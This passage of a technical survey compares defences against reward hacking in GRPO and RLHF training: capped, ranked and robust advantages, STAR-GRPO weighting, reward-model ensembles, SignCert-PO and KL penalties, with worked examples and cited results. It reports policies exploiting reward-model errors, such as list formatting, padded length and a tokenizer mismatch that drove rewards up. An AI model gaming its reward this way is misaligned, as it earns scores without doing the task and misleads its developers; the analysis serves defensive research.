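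A hard cap avoids this problem by making all scores above it exactly equal, which leaves no difference to enlarge. Another option is to keep the sigmoid and subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Fu and colleagues' experiments do not test that combination, because their version of GRPO includes the division.

Their results with GRPO are correspondingly weaker, as the sigmoid reduced reward hacking in one case but did not stop it. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on raw scores, the proxy reward kept rising while the win rate fell from about 68% to 52%, even though every advantage was a z-score. With PAR, proxy reward and win rate also diverged, but the win rate ended near 62%. On Qwen3-4B-Base, raw scores gave a slightly higher final win rate than PAR, 84% compared with 81%.

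### Ranking the responses

Ranks remove an extreme score's influence on the other responses. If GRPO computes z-scores from ranks in the example, the top response gets 1.55 and the other seven range from −1.55 to 1.10, whether the top response scored 23 or 103. This preserves differences among the honest responses, but the exploit still comes first and would get the same 1.55 with a lead of only 0.01.

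Niu and colleagues tested ranks on writing tasks with Qwen3-1.7B. In each group, the best response earned 1, the worst earned 0 and the rest were spaced evenly between. Replacing a reward model's raw scores with ranks raised the result on WritingBench, a test of writing in several fields, from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with another. A new reward model that compares several responses side by side reached 81.3, so better judgements helped far more than a different scale. The comparison measures final writing quality and does not show whether any run involved reward hacking.

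On mathematics, Niu and colleagues ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one and used a reward model to order the answers within each class. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 38.0%, compared with 36.3% for GRPO. When they ordered the answers within each class at random, accuracy was 37.5%, so most of the improvement did not come from the reward model's ordering.

Wen and colleagues' experiments with gradient-based rewards show both the value and the limits of ranking. The collapse described earlier happened after they removed the length correction, even though they kept the ranking and the z-scores. The 3B model's accuracy on GSM8K ended at 0.08% instead of 81.8%.

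Removing the ranks instead left accuracy on mathematics almost unchanged, but the 7B model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro dropped from 43.1% to 34.2%. Wen and colleagues attribute the drop to occasional extreme values in the raw reward. GRPO's z-score was still in place, so if their explanation is correct, the z-score did not stop those values from lowering accuracy. The evidence is mixed, because the 3B model scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro without ranks.

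### Why a robust centre is not enough

Statisticians often replace the mean with the median when a few values may be wrong. In the example, the median is 20.5 whether the top score is 23 or 103. But the algorithm also divides by a scale, and Li and colleagues proved that no choice of scale fixes the problem as long as the raw distances stay in the numerator.

If the algorithm subtracts the median and divides by the root mean square of the distances from it, the exploit's distance of 82.5 accounts for nearly all of that scale, which is 29.2. The exploit's advantage is then 2.83, and the other seven fall between −0.09 and 0.05. If the algorithm instead divides by the median absolute distance, which is 1 here and barely affected by the exploit, the differences between the honest responses are preserved, but the exploit's advantage is 82.5. A single scale either grows with the outlier and nearly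 erases the other differences, or stays small and leaves the outlier's advantage unlimited.

RoVR-GSPO therefore shrinks the distances before computing the scale. It replaces each distance $u$ from the robust centre with

$$\chi(u)=\frac{u}{\sqrt{1+(u/\kappa)^2}},$$

which is close to $u$ for small distances and never exceeds $\kappa$. It then divides by the root mean square of the shrunken distances. In a simplified version with $\kappa=1$, the centre is the value at which the shrunken distances sum to zero, or 20.52 in the example. The distance of the exploit shrinks from 82.5 to almost exactly 1, and that of the response that scored 22 shrinks from 1.48 to 0.83. Their advantages are 1.41 and 1.16, and the seven honest responses span 2.47, nearly as much as without the exploit.

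Li and colleagues tested this on 5,000 groups of 16 responses scored by a real reward model. They shifted one score per group and measured how much of the original difference between the other 15 advantages remained. When the shift was 16 times the standard deviation of all the saved scores, ordinary normalisation kept 3.6% of the difference, using only a robust centre kept 3.5%, and RoVR's bounded distances kept 52%. This is a severe test because the shift was more than 100 times the typical spread within a group, where scores varied much less than they did overall. With a shift a quarter as large, ordinary normalisation kept only 14.5%.

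The gains in actual training were smaller. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reward-model scores and compared RoVR with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that uses one probability ratio per response. Changing only the advantages raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.0 points. Making the probability ratio robust as well increased the gain to 4.0 points. Neither result measures reward hacking, because the training runs contained no known exploit.

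The bounded distances can preserve differences between honest responses only if those responses score differently. If seven responses tie and one scores higher, the simplified version gives the higher-scoring response 2.65, the same as its z-score, whether it is a correct answer or an exploit.

### Using a second score to set a response's influence

Caps, ranks and robust scales all work from one score, whereas Tian and colleagues' STAR-GRPO uses two. In their experiment on medical questions, they computed a weight for each response from the difference $D$ between the training score and the second score:

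$$w=\exp\bigl(-2\max(0,\;D/0.1-1.645)\bigr).$$

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. A response whose training score is 0.1 higher than its second score keeps its full weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.49 at a difference of 0.2 and to 0.009 at 0.4.

STAR applies this weight before it computes the group's centre and scale. Tian and colleagues show why this order matters using the example of a group in which all honest responses score 0 and one suspicious response scores higher. The table gives the advantages for a group of eight in which the suspicious response has a weight of 0.01.

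| Method | Suspicious response | Each honest response |
|---|---|---|
| Z-score, then multiply by the weight | 0.026 | −0.38 |
| Weighted mean and standard deviation, then multiply by the weight | 0.26 | −0.038 |
| STAR | At most 0.01 in size | At most 0.0014 in size |

Multiplying by the weight after normalisation nearly removes the exploit's advantage but still penalises the honest responses for being in the same group. Using the weight in the mean and standard deviation reduces that penalty, but it also shrinks the standard deviation, so the exploit keeps a disproportionately large advantage for its weight. STAR combines a weighted centre with bounded distances and a scale shared across the batch, which keeps the effect on every response at or below the exploit's weight.

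STAR also reduces the whole update when most responses in a group look suspicious. Relative weights alone cannot do this, because halving every weight leaves their proportions unchanged. In the medical experiment, groups of 16 whose weights added up to less than 2 produced no reward update. However, skipping the reward update does not push the policy away from an exploit that already dominates such groups.

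For the medical experiment, Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses against a list of criteria for each question, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite supplied the second score without access to the criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in training, judged the results. The comparison run used GRPO with z-scores.

| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training grader's score | 0.5640 | 0.5492 |
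| Independent judge's score | 0.2706 | 0.3174 |
| Gap between the two | 0.2935 | 0.2318 |
| Criteria credited only by the training grader | 24.6% | 22.0% |

The policy trained with STAR earned a slightly lower proxy reward but a clearly higher score from the independent judge, which is what a defence against reward hacking should achieve. But most of the gap remained, and the comparison used only one run per method.

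Another of their experiments shows that repairing the score can matter more than weighting it. A policy and its reward model used different token vocabularies, but the software passed the policy's token numbers to the reward model untranslated, so the reward model scored different text from what the policy had written. GRPO with z-scores exploited this mismatch, raising the reward from −1.9 to 9.6 while responses grew to the 2,048-token limit. STAR trained on the score of the correctly translated text, used the mismatch only to set the weights, and raised the correct score by 1.8 points. Ordinary GRPO trained on the correct score raised it by 3.2 points, with much shorter responses. The two runs averaged their losses differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of STAR's weights, but it shows that z-scores were sufficient once the reward model received the right text.

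STAR cannot detect an error that affects both scores equally. If both graders add 0.2 to the scores of answers that sound confident, whether or not they are correct, the difference between the scores stays the same. A confident wrong answer therefore keeps its full weight, and training rewards the confidence. The second score helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. Averaging many reward models also works only if their errors differ.

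## Reward-model ensembles compared with group normalisation

Normalisation rescales the scores in a group but adds no evidence about whether a response deserves its score. An ensemble can add such evidence by using several reward models, called members, to score each response separately for the same quality. If the members make different mistakes, a response that exploits one of them will often get an ordinary score from the others, and this disagreement is a warning that the high score may be undeserved.

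### Combining the members' scores

Let $r_{im}$ be the score that member $m$ gives response $i$, $\bar r_i$ the mean of those scores, and $d_i$ their standard deviation, which measures disagreement. The usual ways to turn them into one reward are

$$\bar r_i,\qquad \min_m r_{im},\qquad \bar r_i-\lambda d_i,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement. A developer can also convert each member's scores to z-scores within the group and average those.

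In the example below, three ensemble members agree about A, B and C but not about the exploit D. D's scores differ from their mean of 7 by 5, −1 and −4, so the variance is 42/3 = 14 and the disagreement, measured as the standard deviation, is 3.74. The penalty uses $\lambda=1$.

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus disagreement | Average z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | −0.84 |
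| B | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | −0.02 |
| C | 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0.80 |
| D | 12, 6, 3 | 7 | 3 | 3.26 | 0.05 |

D ties with C under the mean and ranks last under both the minimum and the penalty. If GRPO then computes z-scores from the minimum, D gets −1.52 and the update pushes the policy away from the exploit. Rescaling member 1's scores could not have this effect, because member 1 ranks D first.

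Normalising each member's scores before averaging them limits how much any one member can influence the ensemble. If member 1 gave D a score of 1,200 instead of 12, D's mean raw score would rise to 403, but its average z-score would rise only from 0.05 to 0.07.

If all three members give D a 12, every rule ranks D first, because the mean and the minimum are both 12, the disagreement is zero and the average z-score is 1.67.

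The minimum and the penalty also require the members' scores to share a zero point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that training on comparisons does not provide one, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt leaves every comparison the same. If member 3 scored all four responses 10 points higher, its preferences would not change, but D's minimum would rise to 6, level with B. Mean minus disagreement would put D first, at 7.24 against 5.62 for C, because the members would seem to disagree more about A, B and C than about D. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

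### What the first experiments found

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, treated a seven-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They used it to label pairs of answers, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the same labels with different random seeds. Their penalty used the variance instead of the standard deviation, so its strength depends heavily on the coefficient. In the example, a coefficient of 0.1 gives D a score of 5.6, between A and B, and a coefficient of 0.5 gives it 0.

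The first experiments used best-of-n selection, which samples many responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. With noisy labels and up to 12,500 responses per prompt, selecting by the ensemble's mean score eventually lowered the true reward, but selecting by the minimum or the penalised mean did not. In PPO training, these two rules reduced reward hacking, and adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

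Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement during training. With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean score, but only about 20% when the policy was also penalised for their disagreement. A policy trained on the mean therefore moved towards responses that only some members scored highly.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. They worked with human preference data and compared two kinds of ensemble. In one, the five members came from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. In the other, each member was pretrained separately. On a summarisation task using the largest reward models, best-of-n selection beat the original policy 90% of the time with the separately pretrained ensemble, 87.3% with the ensemble that shared pretraining, and 85.3% with a single reward model.

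Even separately pretrained ensemble members shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, about 50% of its answers ended up in list format, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. These habits also appeared when individual members supplied the reward, so combining the members could not remove them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy far from the data the members learned from, where they all make the same mistake.

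Neither study tested an ensemble against group normalisation, since both used PPO and best-of-n selection.

### Why more members cannot remove a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the limit set by shared errors into a formula. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a part $c$ that all members share and a part $u$ of its own, and that these parts are independent. With $J$ members, the variance of the error in their mean is

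$$\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},$$

while the expected variance between members is $\frac{J-1}{J}\mathrm{Var}(u)$, which does not contain $c$ at all. If both parts have a variance of 1, a single reward model has an error variance of 2 and five members bring it down to 1.2. No number of members can bring it below 1, and their disagreement gives no hint of what remains.

The members' scores alone cannot reveal the shared part of their error either. Adding some amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so three scores of 12 are equally consistent with an excellent answer and with an exploit that fools all three members. Distinguishing the two requires outside evidence, such as a verifier or human ratings. Tian and colleagues' proof about a single score, described earlier, rests on a similar ambiguity.

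An outside judge also makes errors, and Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in a single judge cannot be distinguished from an error shared by all the ensemble's members. They propose using two judges with independent errors, ideally judges of different kinds, such as a verifier and a language model. Eisenstein and colleagues had already seen the benefit of independence when a judge that was not trained on the ensemble's preference data detected more reward hacking than one that was.

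Searching over more candidates makes the remaining error more harmful. Afrin and Shihab bound how far the selected response can fall short of the best of $K$ candidates, and the bound grows with $\sqrt{\log K}$. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 multiplies it by about 1.7. The result covers selection from a fixed policy, and extends to a search that adapts to earlier scores only if the ensemble members' errors stay equally well behaved during the search. Training a policy against the members makes that condition harder to meet.

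### Doubt about a whole group

A penalty for disagreement between ensemble members works by lowering one response's reward relative to the others. If the members disagree equally about every response in a group, the penalty lowers every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the group mean cancels it.

Group normalisation cancels a penalty for ensemble disagreement when the penalty is the same for every response in the group. This is harmless if the members differ only in their zero points, since that difference doesn't affect which response they prefer. In other cases it hides real doubt about which response is better. Suppose two members both score response A 6.5 and response B 5.5 on one prompt. On another prompt, member 1 scores A 9 and B 3, while member 2 scores A 4 and B 8. The means are 6.5 and 5.5 on both prompts, and the standard deviation between members on the second prompt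 is 2.5 for each response, so a penalty based on it lowers both scores equally. GRPO therefore gives A an advantage of 1 and B an advantage of −1 on both prompts, although the members contradict each other on the second. Using the minimum score instead of the mean gives the same advantages, because A's lowest score on the second prompt is 4 and B's is 3.

To express doubt about a whole group, training has to make the update smaller instead of lowering the scores.

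Averaging the members' z-scores does this. On the second prompt, A gets 1 from one member and −1 from the other, so its average advantage is zero. In the example with four responses, each member's squared z-scores add up to 4, but the squares of the averages add up to only 1.35. The averages must serve directly as the advantages, because normalising them again within the group would scale them back up to full size.

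Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, apply the same principle to majority voting. Whether a response agrees with the majority depends partly on which other responses were sampled. They sample extra responses, form many possible groups from them, and average the z-scored advantages over the groups' votes. When an answer wins some votes and loses others, its advantages partly cancel. Averaging also weakens training overall, so they multiply every advantage in the batch by a common factor. They don't rescale each prompt separately because that would erase the differences in certainty between prompts. A reward-model ensemble could use the same batch-wide factor. But a wrong answer that wins nearly every vote would still get a full-size update.

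A single reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train one to predict a range of likely scores for each response. They illustrate why this is needed with four answers to a request for a brief tip. A helpful answer scores 8, but a wordy exploit scores 20 and raises the group mean to 9. Normalisation then gives the helpful answer a z-score of −0.15 and the exploit 1.66.

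Their method treats a wide range as noise. It estimates how much of the variance within the group reflects real differences, $\sigma_s^2$, and multiplies each advantage by

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_i^2},$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the noise variance of response $i$. It also divides by $\sigma_s$ in place of the group's full standard deviation $\sigma$. When all responses are equally uncertain, the result is the usual z-score times $\sigma_s/\sigma$. If real differences make up a quarter of the variance, the update is therefore half its usual size. Pan and colleagues describe this case as ordinary GRPO, but the factor differs between groups, so the method does preserve doubt about a whole group.

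In the paper's illustration, this uncertainty method still gives the helpful answer a negative advantage. The exploit's weight falls nearly to zero, but its score of 20 still counts towards the mean. The reported experiments test only how well the reward model predicts scores. On the half of the test responses where its uncertainty was lowest, it predicted better than the other uncertainty methods on all three datasets, but this does not show whether a policy trained with it would hack less.

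### Whether a slightly different reward model would reverse the update

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) ask how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign of a response's advantage. Their method, SignCert-PO, needs only one reward model, which it compares with slightly altered versions of itself.

A typical reward model turns each response into a list of numbers $h_i$, called features, and computes the score as a weighted sum $w\cdot h_i+b$. The mean-only advantage is then $A_i=w\cdot(h_i-\bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average feature list. Changing the weights $w$ by a vector of length $\varepsilon$ can change this advantage by at most $\varepsilon\lVert h_i-\bar h\rVert$. The smallest change that can flip the sign therefore has length

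$$\Delta_i=\frac{|A_i|}{\lVert h_i-\bar h\rVert}.$$

SignCert-PO replaces each advantage with its worst case over all changes up to length $\varepsilon$, which is $A_i(1-\varepsilon/\Delta_i)$. Suppose one response has an advantage of 2 and features at a distance of 4 from the average, while another has an advantage of 1 and features at a distance of 1. Dividing advantage by distance gives $\Delta$ values of 0.5 and 1. With $\varepsilon=0.4$, the advantages become 0.4 and 0.6, so the response closer to the average is now reinforced more strongly.

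For each batch, the method sets $\varepsilon$ so that a chosen share of the responses, such as 40%, have a $\Delta$ below it. For those responses, the worst-case advantage has the opposite sign, so the update reverses. With $\varepsilon=0.4$, a response at a distance of 1 with an advantage of 0.01 ends up with −0.39. A z-score might instead enlarge the small advantage from such a near-tie and keep its sign.

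Ono and colleagues use mean-only advantages because changing the weights $w$ also changes the group's standard deviation. With z-scores, the simple formula for the worst case no longer holds, and an approximation would take more computation. Dividing by the standard deviation would not change an advantage's sign, because the standard deviation is positive. The method treats each response separately because the advantages in a group sum to zero whatever the weights are, so the worst case of their total would always be zero.

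The table compares SignCert-PO with mean-only training on a single reward model and with a three-member ensemble that used a disagreement penalty. It shows how often a stronger reward model or language model, standing in for the true reward, preferred the policy's response to a reference answer.

| Task and policy | Before training | Mean-only | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
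| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

The ensemble did worse than a single reward model in all four summarisation comparisons and better in both instruction comparisons. Its members were smaller than the single model, to keep the total size similar, but an ensemble of three full-size members did no better with Pythia 1B, at 5.9%. The summarisation results contradict Coste and colleagues' finding that a disagreement penalty always matched or beat a single model, though four of the six ensemble figures come from single runs.

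With Pythia 1B, mean-only training peaked at 55.8% and then fell to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. Most of SignCert-PO's benefit there came from avoiding the decline. It still depended on the KL penalty, because both methods collapsed with a KL coefficient of 0.001. A variant that ignored the features and discounted responses only for having small advantages reached 54.3%, so much of the improvement came from giving less weight to near-ties. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings using the judge that stood in for the true reward, which developers would not have in practice. They did not run GRPO with z-scores, so the results do not show how SignCert-PO compares with full normalisation.

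SignCert-PO detects fragile preferences, those that small changes to the reward model's weights could reverse, so it can miss a mistake that is stable. If an exploit still scores well above the other responses under such changes, SignCert-PO gives it nearly its full advantage.

### The cost of extra scorers

Normalising a group's rewards takes a few operations on scores the algorithm already has. An ensemble requires training and storing several reward models and running each one on every response. Coste and colleagues found little benefit beyond four or five members, so an ensemble can stay small, but five members still require five times as much scoring as a single reward model.

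Ensemble members can share most of their parameters to save memory. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates that ten separate reward models need about 90 GB of storage. With one shared network and ten small output layers, the total was 9.34 GB, and only 20,480 parameters needed training. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three output layers on a shared network reduced reward hacking compared with a single reward model. According to the review of earlier work in *UMM-RM* (2025), members with small trainable additions throughout the network resist hacking better than members that differ only in the output layer. Alternatively, the parameters of several reward models can be averaged into one model. Scoring then takes no more compute than with a single reward model, but there is no disagreement between members to measure.

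*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) retrained small reward models over several rounds and found that the different ways of combining them performed similarly. It recommends choosing a method by how much compute it needs. Of the two model sizes tested, the larger gained more from combining reward models.

Scoring time may matter less than memory. On Pythia 1B, Ono and colleagues measured 7.48 seconds per training step with their ensemble of smaller members and 7.54 seconds with one larger reward model. SignCert-PO took 7.47 seconds because it reuses features that the reward model already computes.

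Reward-model ensembles take less compute when their members share a pretrained network, but the members are then more likely to make the same errors. The most diverse ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments required pretraining five models from scratch at each of three sizes.

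## KL penalties compared with group normalisation

A KL penalty increases with the policy's total distance from a reference model, while normalisation limits only the size of each update, so the two defences seem to complement each other. In GRPO, however, dividing rewards by their spread within the group also changes the penalty's weight relative to the reward.

### The best policy for a fixed reward

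Suppose the reward $r(o)$ of each response never changes, and training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best policy then has a closed form, which Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, use as their point of comparison:

$$\pi^*(o)\;\propto\;e^{r(o)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(o).$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so we divide each value by the total over all responses to make the probabilities sum to 1. This total cancels when we compare two behaviours, so an exploit that leads honest answers by $d$ has its odds multiplied by $e^{d/\beta}$. The table shows the result for an exploit with a lead of 1 that the reference model uses 1% of the time.

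| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Exploit's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |
| 0.04 | 72 billion | Almost exactly 100% |

The exploit makes up more than half of the responses once $\beta$ falls below about 0.22 times the exploit's reward lead. The table would be the same for a correct answer with the same lead and starting share, because the KL penalty measures distance from the reference model, not the quality of the responses.

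In the earlier model of a policy with two behaviours, the penalty turns the mean-only gradient $d\,p(1-p)$ into

$$p(1-p)\Bigl[d-\beta\Bigl(\log\tfrac{p}{1-p}-\log\tfrac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

The second term in the brackets grows as the policy moves, and the gradient reaches zero when the logit has risen by $d/\beta$.

This limit holds only if the reference model stays fixed. If the current policy replaces the reference after each round of training, every round multiplies the odds of the exploit by $e^{d/\beta}$. Ten full rounds with $\beta=1$ then raise the exploit's probability from 1% to 99.6%, the same as a single round with $\beta=0.1$.

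### How dividing by the spread weakens the penalty

The closed form applies to raw rewards. GRPO instead uses $(r-\bar r)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the within-group spread. For one prompt, and with $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ held at their current values, the objective is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\bar r}{\sigma}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Multiplying an objective by a positive number doesn't change which policy maximises it. Multiplying this one by $\sigma$ gives

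$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\bar r-\beta\sigma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

which is the raw reward with a penalty of $\beta\sigma$. If the spread falls from 1.5 to 0.15 while $\beta$ stays the same, the penalty becomes ten times weaker relative to the raw score. With $\beta=1$, a lead of 0.3 multiplies a response's odds by 1.2 at the larger spread and by 7.4 at the smaller one.

One setting of $\beta$ therefore gives every prompt a different effective penalty, and the penalty is weakest where the scores carry the least information about the task. For example, in a group where every response fails and only a side reward varies, with a spread of 0.01, a $\beta$ of 0.04 acts as a $\beta$ of 0.0004 would with raw rewards.

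The equivalence is only local, because the spread changes with the policy. An exploit with a lead of $d$ produces a spread of $d\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is $0.1d$ when the policy exploits 1% of the time, $0.5d$ at 50% and $0.1d$ again at 99%. The effective penalty therefore strengthens until the policy exploits half the time, then weakens. Vojnovic and Yun point out this later weakening, writing that the penalty counts for less as a policy concentrates on one output.

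If every score in a group is equal, the z-scores are zero, but the KL penalty remains because GRPO adds it to the loss separately. The penalty then pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

### Where GRPO settles

Since the spread keeps changing, the closed form does not show where GRPO ends up. Vojnovic and Yun therefore look for stationary policies, meaning policies that are still optimal when the samples are drawn from them. Their analysis leaves out ratio clipping, which has little effect when steps are small.

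They first show that GRPO's penalty is not quite what it appears to be. Its estimate has the correct average value when the current policy supplies the samples, but its gradient is that of the divergence taken in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. For a prompt with two possible answers and large groups, the policy settles where the push from the z-scores equals the pull of this penalty:

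$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}=\beta\,(p-p_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the higher-scoring answer. The equation does not include the size of its lead, so the result depends on which answer scores higher but not by how much. Vojnovic and Yun also prove that $p$ is at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$ if the answer had any nonzero probability in the reference model, however small. With $\beta=0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath* and the default they cite from a popular training library, this minimum is 99.84%.

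With mean-only advantages, the left side of the equation becomes $d\,p(1-p)$, which does depend on the lead. The next table compares the two for an exploit that starts at 1%.

| Exploit's lead | Mean-only, $\beta=0.04$ | Z-score, $\beta=0.04$ | Mean-only, $\beta=10$ | Z-score, $\beta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.3% | 99.84% | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 0.05 | 23% | 99.84% | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 96% | 99.84% | 1.1% | 2.6% |
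| 10 | 99.6% | 99.84% | 10% | 2.6% |
| 4,000 | 99.999% | 99.84% | 99.8% | 2.6% |

With the usual small $\beta$, z-scores let an exploit with a trivial reward lead take over almost completely, whereas mean-only advantages would have kept its share small. With a $\beta$ of 10, combining z-scores with the KL penalty works as proposed, and even a reward lead of 4,000 raises the exploit's share by only 1.6 percentage points. But a correct answer that starts at 1% would also rise only to 2.6%, so a penalty this strong prevents most learning.

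Smaller groups weaken the push slightly. With groups of two and $\beta=0.04$, Vojnovic and Yun's formula gives 96.0%. For groups of eight, balancing the penalty against Bay and Yearick's exact formula for the average update gives 98.5%. Both figures come from treating a whole response as a single choice and assuming that training converges, so a short run may end well below them.

The direction of the divergence matters most when the exploit is already common. If developers replace GRPO's penalty with the ordinary divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the balance becomes

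$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\beta\Bigl(\log\tfrac{p}{1-p}-\log\tfrac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\Bigr).$$

As $p$ approaches 1, the left side grows much faster than the right, because the spread shrinks towards zero. Vojnovic and Yun show that for a small enough $\beta$ the two sides are never equal and the policy goes to $p=1$. For an exploit that starts at 1%, this happens when $\beta$ is below about 0.40. With $\beta=0.5$, there are two stationary points, at 38% and 91%. Small updates move the policy towards the first and away from the second, so an exploit that passed 91% would continue to 100%. On raw rewards with a lead of 1, the same penalty would hold an exploit that starts at 1% to 6.9%.

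### Large rounds instead of small steps

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studies the same objective with rewards of 0 and 1, but assumes that each round finds the best policy for the current advantages before new samples are drawn. The ordinary KL divergence from a fixed reference model supplies the penalty. If the previous policy earned the reward with probability $p_{n-1}$, the next one earns it with odds of

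$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}\right).$$

The normaliser is in the exponent, next to $\beta$, so the product $\beta\sigma$ appears again. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the expression finite when the spread is zero. Mroueh notes that without $\varepsilon$ the sequence is not guaranteed to have a fixed point.

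Suppose the reference model earns the reward 1% of the time, $\beta$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-5}$. The initial spread is 0.1, so the exponent is about 10 and the first round raises the probability to 99.6%. The spread is then smaller, and after two more rounds the probability is practically 1. Small updates under the same objective would have stopped at about 15%. The full round overshoots that stationary point because it uses the initial spread throughout, even as the policy changes. With $\beta=3$, the probability rises from 1% to 22%, falls to 2%, then settles near 5%.

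Mroueh proves that the success rate at the fixed point always exceeds the reference model's, and presents this as an explanation of why GRPO works. The formula depends only on whether a response earns the reward, so by the same theorem, GRPO also amplifies an exploit that the verifier accepts. Mroueh also cites evidence from the development of the Tülu 3 models that a weak KL penalty can lead to reward hacking even when a program checks the constraints.

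### Overoptimisation at a given distance

A penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference model helps only if the proxy reward remains reliable at that distance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes with distance. A large reward model stood in for human judgement, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels. As training against a proxy moved the policy away from its starting point, the large model's score first rose and then fell. With $D=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the curve for reinforcement learning was close to

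$$D\,(a-b\log D),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. Larger proxies allowed higher peaks.

They also trained with different KL penalties. At a given distance, a stronger penalty gave a higher proxy reward but no measurable gain in the large model's score. In their set-up, the penalty therefore worked much like early stopping, because it changed how far the policy moved along the curve but not the curve's shape. They used PPO and warned that this result might depend on their training settings. A penalty that weakens with the within-group spread would be an unreliable way to choose the stopping point.

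### Errors with heavy tails

KL divergence is a poor guide to safety when a tiny change in behaviour can earn an enormous score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if the reward's errors have heavy tails, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with almost no gain in true quality. A tail is heavy when the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

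For example, suppose the chance that the reference model's response scores above $t$ is $1/t^2$, and the highest scores are all errors. One response in a trillion then scores above a million, and such responses score two million on average. A new policy could produce such responses 0.1% of the time and otherwise behave exactly as before. Its average score would rise by about 2,000, while its divergence from the reference would be only

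$$0.001\,\log\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}}+0.999\,\log 0.999\approx 0.02.$$

Users would see the same quality as before in 999 of 1,000 responses. Even a $\beta$ of 1,000 would reduce this policy's gain by only 20 points. A policy that produced higher scores less often could gain more with a smaller divergence, so no value of $\beta$ is enough. In the closed form, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is infinite and no best policy exists.

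When the tail is light, as in a normal distribution, extreme scores are so rare that the KL divergence needed to produce them grows faster than the scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved that if the errors are also independent of true quality, a weak enough penalty allows large gains in true quality. The open reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors. A language model with a length limit can write only finitely many responses, so its scores have a maximum. But the example shows that a finite range can be wide enough to cause the problem.

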